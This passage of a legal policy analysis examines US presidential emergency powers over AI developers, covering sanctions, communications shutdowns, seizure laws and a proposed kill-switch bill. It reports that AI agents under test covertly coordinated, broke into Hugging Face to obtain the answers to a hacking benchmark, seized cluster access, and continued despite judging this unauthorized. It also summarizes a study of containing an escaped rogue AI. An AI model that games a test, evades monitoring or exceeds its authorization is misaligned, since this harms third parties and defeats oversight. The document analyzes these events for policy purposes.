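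The 2023 order covers outbound investment. Treasury's rules under it took effect in January 2025 and restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) renewed the emergency underlying those rules on August 3.

### The unfinished rule for cloud companies

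A foreign attacker who cannot buy AI chips can rent them from an American cloud company. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department published its proposal on January 29, 2024 (Commerce Department, 2024).

Under the proposal, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programs, much as banks do. Commerce could also use "special measures" to restrict malicious foreign actors' access, according to BIS, its export-control bureau. LawAI adds that cloud companies would have to report any foreign transaction that could lead to someone training an advanced model useful for malicious cyber activity.

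The duty to report large training runs came from Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked, but the identity checks came from Trump's 2021 order, which remains in force. Commerce appears never to have finalized either part, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as a proposal. A president could ask Commerce to finalize the identity-check requirement quickly after an attack, but cloud companies would still need time to sort their existing customers.

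Commerce has since dealt with part of the problem through export controls. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) aimed the rule at data centers in third countries. By controlling the chips, Commerce avoided treating remote access itself as an export. But the rule probably does little to stop an attacker who rents chips inside the United States, where identity checks would be most useful.

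### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA does not let the president stop information from crossing the border. This exemption began with a 1988 amendment by Representative Howard Berman, a California Democrat, to protect Americans' right to receive information from any country, according to the encyclopedia article *International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The original wording, preserved by CustomsMobile, exempted publications, films, photographs, tapes and "other informational materials", unless certain export controls already applied to them. In 1994, Congress broadened the exemption to cover any information "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

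In 2020, Trump used IEEPA and the 2019 emergency to try to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions under the exemption, finding that they probably amounted to indirect regulation of the videos and other informational materials that people shared on the app. Congress later passed a separate law on TikTok.

A model's answers plausibly qualify for the same protection. When a user in Toronto receives an essay or a picture from an American model, information crosses the border. Under the 1994 wording, it doesn't matter that a computer delivered it over the internet, and the exemption does not require a human author.

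The government's best reply would be that it was regulating a service. Treasury has long interpreted the exemption narrowly, limiting it to materials that are complete and already exist at the time of the transaction. A chatbot's answer does not exist when the customer buys a subscription, so on Treasury's view a subscription would look more like hiring a writer than buying a book. But this requirement comes from Treasury's regulations, not the act. Judges have had less reason to accept it since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

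Published weights have almost the opposite strengths. They exist in full when someone downloads them, so they meet Treasury's test, and they are free to anyone. But they don't inform a human reader. LawAI points out, in discussing free speech, that weights are instructions for a computer and that people cannot read them. The government could argue on the same grounds that weights are a machine part in digital form. A developer could respond that people also need a machine to read a CD-ROM, which Congress listed in the exemption.

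The argument that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers model weights seems somewhat stronger for published weights than for weights a company keeps secret, because the exemption most plainly protects publication. No court has decided either question. The exemption does not cover some materials that export law already controls, but the export-control provision that Lutnick used against Anthropic in June forbids controls on informational materials, so the two rules are circular. A government lawyer would do better to rely on export powers without that restriction than to argue about which exemption comes first.

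Training data raises the same problem. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that officials can use existing law to stop American companies from selling it to Chinese laboratories. Such a sale clearly involves a foreign interest, so it would fall within IEEPA's general powers. But a collection of texts or expert answers is fairly obviously information, and a seller would cite the exemption.

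The exemption does not protect a person's assets. If Treasury sanctioned a Chinese laboratory, it could freeze the laboratory's American assets and forbid Americans to pay for access to its models. Americans could still argue that they were free to download the laboratory's published weights, so sanctions would hurt the laboratory more than they limited the use of its model.

### The 2026 tariff decision

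The exemption limits what the president can control under IEEPA, and the Supreme Court's tariff decision of February 20, 2026, concerns which methods of control the president can use. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA to impose a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican imports and tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. Seven small businesses and 12 states challenged the tariffs in two lawsuits.

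The Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the relevant clause lists nine things the president may do but does not mention tariffs or duties. "Regulate" ordinarily means to control by rules, and the government could not name any statute in which the word included a power to tax.

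Reading IEEPA to authorize tariffs would also have made part of it unconstitutional, because the act gives the president the same power over exports as over imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. No earlier president had used the act for tariffs in its half century of existence. The government argued that the act allows bans, so it should also allow tariffs, which are milder, but Roberts considered tariffs a different kind of power because they raise revenue.

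Only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine. They refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, or for tariffs on the ground that they affect foreign affairs. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that these six justices shared a reading of IEEPA's text. Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh dissented.

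The decision leaves most of the act intact. The Court expressly declined to set the limits of the power to regulate imports. It described the nine powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. A president can therefore still freeze a foreign laboratory's assets or forbid an American developer to sell to it. But IEEPA would not authorize a levy on foreign users of American models, or a fee on foreign chipmakers for entering the US market.

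An order against an American developer's business at home would be harder to defend. The three justices who used the major questions doctrine would want clear authorization from Congress. Gorsuch noted that the dissenters had joined some earlier decisions applying the doctrine. Their argument for relaxing it here concerned foreign affairs, so it would be less persuasive if an order mainly affected Americans. Kagan's group might not need the doctrine, since the act requires a foreign interest. The government could therefore lose the votes of all three groups.

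### Reaching an American developer through its foreign ties

The act requires only that a foreign country or national have "any interest" in the property, and almost every large AI developer has some foreign investors, users and staff. Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury keep the assets of Global Relief Foundation frozen during an investigation into suspected links to terrorism. The foundation was an American corporation, but the judges reasoned that foreigners could have an interest in its money because it held that money for their benefit.

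The comparison is limited because an AI company holds its computers and weights for its own business. One way to apply the Act to such a company is through its foreign investors. Suppose two Chinese funds under sanctions own 30 percent and 15 percent of an American developer. The developer would have to freeze their shares and stop paying them dividends, but it could otherwise keep operating, because a long-standing Treasury rule extends sanctions to a whole company only if blocked owners together hold at least 50 percent. If the smaller fund owned 20 percent instead of 15, the sanctions would cover the whole developer.

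The president could try to set a lower threshold by order. A government lawyer would stress the word "any" and argue that a shareholder has at least an indirect interest in everything the company owns. But that reading would bring nearly every listed American company under IEEPA because of a single foreign shareholder, and judges tend to look for clearer words from Congress before accepting a result that broad. Under ordinary company law, shareholders also own only their shares, not the company's servers.

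The president has more grounds to use IEEPA when a model has foreign users. LawAI suggests that an order could require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The government would not have to prove that using a model is an export, because a foreign customer has an interest in the subscription. An immediate order might force a developer that could not identify its foreign users to cut off all users, as in June. But any developer could raise the informational-materials exemption.

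Foreign staff are the least promising route. A French engineer has an interest in her salary and perhaps in company shares, which the president could regulate, but she has no property interest in the weights she works on. The deemed export rule fits her situation better because it depends on who receives the technology rather than who owns it.

None of these connections makes the threat foreign. If an American agent malfunctions, the developer's Canadian customers and Japanese shareholders did not cause the problem. Stopping sales to the customers would not restore the hospitals, and a court could reasonably ask how the order dealt with the declared emergency.

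The government's strongest answer would be to redefine the threat as foreign spies who are likely to steal or misuse a powerful American model. That would probably satisfy the foreign-source requirement, and it could justify blocking the spies' accounts or banning sales to suspicious customers. Justifying an order to stop a training run would be harder, because a spy who hopes to steal the model's weights does not yet have a property interest in them, and the run may involve only American machines, money and staff.

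### The three crises, and doubt about who is to blame

IEEPA fits Case 1, the domestic accident, least well because the case meets neither foreign requirement. The existing cyber emergency does not cover domestic accidents, and a new declaration would also require a threat with a foreign source. A president who falsely declared a foreign threat could order the developer to stop serving foreign customers, but the agent would keep running on American networks.

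Officials might not know for days whether they were facing Case 1 or Case 2. Suppose investigators trace the agent's instructions to a rented server in Romania. A foreign intelligence service may have sent them, or an American may have rented the server to hide his location. While it investigated, Treasury could use the existing cyber emergency to freeze the suspected foreigners' accounts and demand payment records from the banks. In those first days, Treasury could therefore make more use of IEEPA than the facts might later justify.

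Suspecting that a foreigner sent the instructions does not establish that the foreigner has an interest in the contract between an American developer and an American hospital. Treasury could use the act to pursue the account behind the server, but it would need another power to switch off the agent.

If investigators then found that an American had acted alone, the freeze would lose its legal basis but stay in effect until Treasury lifted it or a court intervened, which could take time. Judges seldom question a president's statement that a threat exists, and IEEPA lets the government show them classified evidence without showing it to the other side. A president who wanted to act quickly would therefore have some incentive to call an unclear attack foreign and correct the claim later.

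Mixed causes would be even harder to classify. An American company might build its agent on a Chinese model with published weights, and the agent might fail without anyone instructing it to. The government could argue that a substantial part of the threat came from China. The company's own choices about training, testing and release would weaken that argument, and IEEPA does not define "substantial". Even if the source counted as foreign, the company's copy of the model and its contracts with hospitals might involve no foreign interest.

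Case 2, the foreign attack, meets every condition. On the day officials identified the intelligence service, its front companies and the people who ran the operation, Treasury could block their property without a new emergency declaration. IEEPA's section on cyber theft also covers foreigners who knowingly benefit from stolen American technology, so a foreign laboratory that used the weights to build its own model would risk sanctions. If the attack qualified as an attack under the confiscation clause, the president could also confiscate the attackers' American property.

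How much this hurts the attackers depends on what they have within reach of US law. An intelligence service probably keeps little money in American banks. Its suppliers are more exposed, because a foreign chip dealer or cloud company may need dollars and American customers. Treasury could threaten to sanction those companies if they kept helping, which might limit the use of the stolen model more than freezing the spies' own accounts would. IEEPA would help less in making the laboratory whose model was stolen improve its security, since most of that work involves no foreigner.

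In Case 3, the foreign lead, the president could act under the existing 2023 emergency. Treasury could tighten the limits on American investment or block the rival's leading laboratories. The most recent evidence that such pressure can slow a rival comes from export controls. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot AI, who said that losing all overseas computing power could lengthen the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, could see its next flagship delayed until 2027.

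Those forecasts come from unnamed people, and American companies' defenses against distillation caused part of Z.AI's delay. The forecasts still suggest that a rival is vulnerable where it depends on foreign suppliers. Sanctions could add to that pressure by deterring foreign data centers and banks from serving the rival. They would have less effect on a state that already had its own chips and money, and would not give American laboratories more computing power.

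## Emergency control of communications networks, and the missing power to shut down a model

Sanctions and export controls can cut foreigners off from a model, but neither clearly lets the president order an American developer to shut it down. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) seems to come closer, because it lets the president close communications facilities or put the government in charge of them. But Congress wrote it for radio, telephones and telegraphs, and the president can use it on wire networks only during war or the threat of war.

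### What each subsection allows

The text on GovInfo sets a separate condition for using each power. The rules it mentions are from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone service.

| Subsection | Trigger | What the president may do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority | A war in which the United States is engaged | Tell carriers to put essential defense communications first |
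| (b) Obstruction | The same | Use troops to stop people from blocking communications by force |
| (c) Radio | A proclaimed war, threat of war, public peril, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Suspend or amend FCC rules, close stations, or put them under government control |
| (d) Wire | A proclaimed state or threat of war involving the United States | Do the same to wire facilities, until six months after the war or threat ends at the latest |

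For AI, the most important distinction is between radio and wire, because data centers send most of their traffic over fiber-optic cable. A president could proclaim a public peril after almost any serious accident and then act against broadcasters or mobile phone networks, but closing a cable link would require proclaiming at least a threat of war. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, written during the 2020 election campaign, omits this condition when it describes the power over internet and telephone networks.

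The condition may not limit the president much, because the act does not define war or a threat of war. FCC rules circularly define a "wartime emergency" as an event that permits the president to use section 706. Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher who has worked at the FCC, points this out in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. Older court decisions also favor the president. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court refused to examine whether the president had abused a similar wartime power over telephone lines.

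LawAI doubted that the navigational-aid clause in subsection (c) would cover a data center. The clause applies only to devices useful beyond five miles. Congress clarified it in 1951 to deal with transmitters that might help an enemy navigate, which supports LawAI's doubt. A heart implant is unlikely to serve as a navigational aid, though Reason (2019) suggests that the law reaches even implanted heart devices.

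If the government uses or controls a facility, it owes the owner just compensation. The president sets the amount and asks Congress for the money. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for more. The section provides no compensation for a facility that the president closes without using or controlling it. To be paid, its owner would have to argue that the closure was a taking of private property, for which the Constitution requires payment.

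The penalties are small. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, and an individual up to $1,000 and a year in prison. The maximum rises to $20,000 and 20 years for someone who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

### How presidents have used it

Radio licenses under a 1912 law already allowed the president to close or seize stations in war, public peril or disaster. The president also received authority over telephone and telegraph systems during the First World War, but according to a congressional report from before the 1942 amendment, that authority was no longer in force. When the Justice Department (1941) reviewed the president's options in June 1941, section 706 gave him control of radio stations but not of wire systems.

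President Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on radio stations and priority communications on December 10, 1941, three days after Pearl Harbor. Congress added power over wire communications in January 1942, and Roosevelt (1942) cited it in an order on March 6. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* is therefore wrong to claim that no president has invoked the section's war powers. Truman revoked the wartime orders in 1947.

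No president has used section 706 to shut down the internet. FEMA's *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications* treats the section as a basis for the rules under which broadcasters and mobile phone companies carry emergency alerts. A standing executive order delegates most of the section's powers to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, currently Michael Kratsios. The president must still issue the proclamation, but would not have to decide during a crisis who should carry it out.

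### Does "wire communication" include the internet?

The Communications Act defines wire communication broadly, as the transmission of writing, signals, pictures and sounds of all kinds by wire, cable or a similar connection, along with the facilities and services incidental to the transmission. An internet provider's cables and switching equipment fit this definition fairly easily, though nobody in 1942 had such a network in mind.

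The structure of section 706 also helps the government, because subsection (a) applies only to a "carrier" while subsection (d) applies to any "facility or station for wire communication". Whether internet providers are carriers has been in dispute for years, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's latest attempt to treat them as carriers. Even if they aren't, the government could still claim the power to close their facilities under subsection (d). In a 2010 report that Brookings quotes, a Senate committee assumed that the president could "shut a network down", but this is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1942.

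Cloud companies are harder to classify because they both move data and process it. A cloud company's private fiber network looks like a wire facility, but its servers look more like the equipment at either end of a telephone call than the lines that carry it. A government lawyer would respond that the definition includes the receipt and delivery of communications, and that a server does both when it receives a customer's question and returns an answer.

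That argument is weakest for a data center that trains models. Its chips exchange enormous amounts of data over cables, but they do so to perform a calculation. If internal cabling made a building a facility "for wire communication", the president could close almost any modern office or factory in the same way. A court applying the major questions doctrine would probably want clearer words before accepting that. The company could add that subsection (d) begins with the power to suspend FCC rules for wire facilities, which suggests that Congress was thinking of businesses the FCC regulates, and the FCC does not regulate AI training.

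In *Dakota Central*, the Supreme Court distinguished the abuse of a power that Congress had granted, which it would not review, from the lack of any power. Whether a data center is a wire facility is a question about what Congress granted, so the case would not prevent a court from reviewing it.

A president could avoid much of the dispute by closing only a data center's outside connections. Those lines carry communications in the ordinary sense, and telecommunications companies often own them. The order would still require a proclaimed threat of war, and the computers inside could keep running.

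### Slowing traffic instead of stopping it

Conaty is more worried about subsection (a). He argues that a president who can give some communications priority could deliberately degrade online forums the administration considers hostile, or slow the data centers behind them. This would attract less attention than a shutdown, and carriers that obeyed would be immune from penalties and liability.

Priority slows other traffic only when a network is short of capacity. Suppose a link can carry 100 gigabits per second and its customers want to send 90. If the government claims priority for 5 gigabits of defense traffic, everything still fits. If it claims priority for 80, the other customers must share the remaining 20. To slow a particular AI company, officials would have to claim far more capacity than national defense plausibly needs, or order the carrier to hold back that company's traffic.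 Subsection (a) authorizes "preference or priority" for essential communications, and an order aimed at slowing a disfavored company seems to fall outside that authority.

Even a successful order would disrupt a chatbot more than a training run. People reach a chatbot over outside networks, so congestion would make it slow or unusable. Training happens mostly inside the data center, where the carrier has no role once the data has arrived.

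Conaty proposes three changes to subsection (a):

- tie "war" to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on committing troops without a declaration of war;
- add a free speech clause like the one that already forbids the FCC to censor radio;
- give affected companies a quick route to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

Members of Congress have also tried to narrow the section. In September 2020, Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and a bipartisan group introduced a bill to amend it, according to Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies*. Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, also proposed limits on communications shutdowns. None of these efforts succeeded, and Congress has not changed the section since 1951 except to renumber it in 1984.

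### What a shutdown would achieve

Closing a network stops a model from sending instructions to systems elsewhere, but the model keeps running on the machines that host it. This may be enough if an agent is attacking a hospital over the internet, though any copy the agent has already placed inside the hospital's network may keep working there.

The most detailed public study of a wider shutdown comes from RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had escaped human control, was spreading around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

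Vermeer looked at disrupting the systems that direct internet traffic, disabling the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, and physically disconnecting major junctions. He doubted that any of these would work reliably. The internet has very few central points of failure, and many of the organizations that run it are outside American control. The directory seemed the most manageable target, but it exists mainly for human convenience, and a capable AI could probably do without it. Disconnecting junctions would slow traffic but leave too many other routes open.

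Shutting down the internet would be enormously disruptive because hospitals, banks, emergency services and the armed forces all depend on it. An unprepared shutdown could injure many people. It would also obstruct the response, because even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer's other options also had serious drawbacks. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space might damage electronics, but they could also wreck the power grid and provoke nuclear retaliation. He thought AI tools built to hunt the rogue AI, or to compete with it for computing power, were more likely to work, but they remain speculative and might also escape control. He concluded that governments need to coordinate plans before a crisis and that prevention matters most.

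His study excluded local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a particular data center, though he thought these would probably be an important part of any response. They would also be the sensible place to start in most accidents, but officials would need to know where the AI was running. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, also found that identifying the source was a key need.

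The developer is usually in the best position to stop its own model, but doing so is not always simple. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a powerful system runs on many computers at once, so it can't be stopped by switching off a single machine. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defenses that detect suspicious behavior by AI agents, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need.

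### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking test they were trying to pass.

The trouble started during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in an internal software service, and some reached the internet through it. OpenAI staff noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who later handled a service outage did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the service in early July, which incidentally erased the notes, and testing resumed. By July 8 the agents had built a new message board.

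The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents shared discoveries and divided the work. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online, and over the next few days the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. They obtained limited private data. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, but continued.

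Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company connected the two events on July 20 and disclosed its role the next day. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, also took part. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it, according to OpenAI (2026).

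Two companies ended the incident without a government order. Section 706 would have helped little, because no foreign state was involved and there was no threat of war. A shutdown order would not have helped before July 16, because nobody outside OpenAI knew the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI did not know what they were doing. OpenAI has since been working on automatic shutdown procedures for severe cases, so that it does not have to wait for a person to notice the problem.

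### How the government responded

The White House mostly monitored events. An official said Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked into three companies, and two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters were blaming his ties to the industry for the limited response.

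On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing and expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. In September, ten House members from both parties urged House leaders to move quickly on AI bills that committees had already approved (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*).

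The administration's framework for overseeing the most powerful models did not fill the gap. The final version that officials showed to companies in early August had no process for reporting incidents to the public, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 to create the missing power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The president would not have to declare an emergency.

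The secretary would first have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- the model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

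*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that a prediction of harm would not be enough, but broader in that its loss-of-control category has no minimum harm. An agent that deleted a customer's files to finish a task faster might qualify. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the incident, so a minor lapse might justify suspending one account but not withdrawing the model.

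The company would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. A model could be offline for a week before the company got a reply. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

A company that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Ten days of defiance could bring a $200 million fine, compared with $5,000 under section 706. Companies would also have to keep a working shutdown capability ready and report incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or face fines of up to $2 million a day.

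The bill applies only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. These limits exempt small developers, but they might also exclude the case that prompted the bill. OpenAI's research model had no outside customers, and it misbehaved during a structured test. The government could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents escaped, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had many customers. It would be safer to cover internal models explicitly.

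CISA, the agency in charge, might also struggle. The Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The agency may no longer have the experts needed to judge whether a model has concealed its intentions.

Rep. Ted Lieu said on August 6 that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Until Congress acts, AI remains subject to state laws and general-purpose federal statutes (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The June export order showed that the government can make a company withdraw a model, but the order depended on foreign users and a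 doubtful reading of the law.

### Section 706 in the three crises

In Case 1, the domestic accident, the president could proclaim a public peril or disaster and use the radio subsection the same day. That would help mainly with repairs, because the government could relax FCC rules, as far as the FCC itself lawfully could, to free radio frequencies for hospitals and repair crews. Closing mobile networks would make things worse for the hospitals and would hardly affect an agent running in a data center. The president could not use the wire subsection unless he or she could present an American company's mistake as a threat of war. The Kill Switch Act would fit this case much better, since the secretary could order the developer to stop the agent without closing the networks.

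Case 2, the foreign attack, gives the president a plausible basis for proclaiming a threat of war. Officials could then close the links the attackers were using, or take temporary control of a network to protect it. If the attackers had rented American servers, closing those connections might interrupt the attack, but they could move to others and would still have the stolen weights. The president could give defense traffic priority only during an actual war. It is unclear whether a cyberattack starts a war, although a president who claimed that it did could cite *Dakota Central* in support. A Kill Switch order would not reach the stolen copy, because the order could bind only the company from which the weights were stolen.

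In Case 3, the foreign lead, there is nothing to shut down. A president might describe the rival's progress as a threat of war to take control of American networks, but controlling them would not produce better models or more chips. If the government wanted the laboratories' computers, it would have a stronger claim under the laws on seizing property and production than under a communications statute.

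## Taking control of a laboratory: seizure, secrecy orders and electricity

Two federal laws still let the president seize a plant whose owner won't fill a military order. Congress wrote both with factories in mind, and it let a broader power to take property expire in 1953. To take over an AI company without a new law, a president would have to argue that one of the two laws covers it or claim the power directly from the Constitution, as Truman did unsuccessfully in 1952.

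### The steel seizure case

In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steel companies and their workers failed to agree on new contracts. President Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, but the board's report didn't resolve it, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Nearly every weapon needed steel, and Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea.

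Little changed inside the mills. The order, reprinted in full in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), left the existing managers in place and let the companies keep paying dividends. The commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to run the mills for the government.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2, 55 days after the order, the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to issue it. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that no statute authorized this seizure. At the time, the Defense Production Act had a procedure for taking property, but the government had not followed it and called it "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief may take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

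Justice Robert Jackson agreed, and later courts have relied on his separate opinion more than on Black's. He sorted presidential actions by how they relate to what Congress has done:

1. If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest, and courts strongly presume that the action is lawful.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory.
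3. If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest. The president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Truman had not used any of the methods Congress had already provided: seizing a plant that disobeyed a government order, condemning property (taking it through a legal proceeding and paying for it), and delaying strikes that threatened the whole country.

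The decision leaves some room for a president facing an attack. Justice Harold Burton, who was in the majority, wrote that the strike was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack" and left open what a president could do in one. Justice Tom Clark thought the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress has not set a procedure for it. At least five of the nine justices, including the three dissenters, were therefore willing to consider a seizure without a statute in some emergency.

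If foreign hackers were using a data center in Ohio to black out hospitals, a president could cite Burton and Clark to justify taking control of it for a few hours. Their opinions would give much less support for running a laboratory for months, since Congress would have time to act.

### The requisition power that expired in 1953

Title II of the original Defense Production Act let the government requisition materials, property and facilities for the national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. It would have suited a government takeover of an AI laboratory fairly well, because it could have covered both chips and data centers. But Clark noted that the government could take real estate only through ordinary condemnation proceedings, so it could have seized the chips more easily than the building that housed them.

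Title II lapsed on June 30, 1953 (Levin 2025), under section 11 of that year's amendments to the act (Nicastro 2024). A president who followed Title II would have been in Jackson's first category, with Congress's authority behind the seizure. Without it, a president who took a laboratory's chips would have to argue for the second category.

The government could argue that Congress has taken no position on requisitions, because it let the power expire while winding down the controls of the Korean War and never voted to forbid requisitions in a later crisis. But Congress has renewed other parts of the act more than 50 times without restoring Title II, and it has kept two narrower seizure laws that carry conditions. A court would probably conclude that Congress has decided when the president may seize a plant, which would put any other seizure for military production in the third category.

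Rejected bills can also count against a president. Black gave weight to Congress's refusal in 1947 to allow seizures in labor emergencies. If Congress voted down the AI Kill Switch Act, a president who later claimed an inherent power to shut down a model would face the same objection. A bill that expired without a vote would be weaker evidence of what Congress wanted.

### The two seizure laws that remain

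One surviving law is a clause of the Military Selective Service Act, the statute behind the draft. The other is an industrial mobilization law in title 10 of the U.S. Code. Congress moved it from section 2538 to section 4882 in a renumbering that took effect in January 2022, so older articles cite the former number. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* and the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* set these terms:

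| | Selective Service clause (50 U.S.C. 3816) | Industrial mobilization law (10 U.S.C. 4882) |
|---|---|---|
| When the president may place an order | Whenever prompt delivery serves national security | During war or when war is imminent |
| What the order may cover | "Articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the former Atomic Energy Commission | "Necessary products or materials" that the company makes or could make |
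| What allows a seizure | The company "refuses or fails" to fill the order as required | The company refuses |
| What the president may seize | Any "plant, mine, or other facility" of that company | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or necessary military supplies |
| Delay | Notice to Congress and a wait of 60 days in session if the order exceeds $25 million | None |
| Payment for the plant | Fair and just rental | Fair and just rental |
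| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison and a $50,000 fine | Three years in prison and a fine under the general criminal code |

Under both laws, the president has to place an order before seizing a laboratory. A laboratory that fills the order on time keeps its property, however dangerous officials think its models are. Clark pointed out that the words "or fails" made the 1948 Selective Service clause broader than earlier clauses, which applied only when a company refused an order. A company that tried its best but delivered late could therefore lose its plant under the 1948 clause, but probably not under the mobilization law.

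Presidents used the earlier versions in wartime. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt cited the 1940 forerunner of the Selective Service clause when he ordered the seizure of a vacuum-tube maker's plants in Owensboro, Kentucky. He said a labor dispute threatened to interrupt production, according to the order as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944). Vacuum tubes had many of the uses in electronics that chips have now, so a chip factory would be the most natural modern target.

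### Would a data center or a model count?

A data center is plausibly an "other facility" under the Selective Service clause, but the clause covers only facilities belonging to the company that failed to fill the order. Many AI developers rent computing power. Anthropic, for example, gets some of its computing power from Amazon. If Anthropic refused an order, the president could seize Anthropic's own premises but not Amazon's data centers. Officials would have to place a separate order with Amazon, which might fill it.

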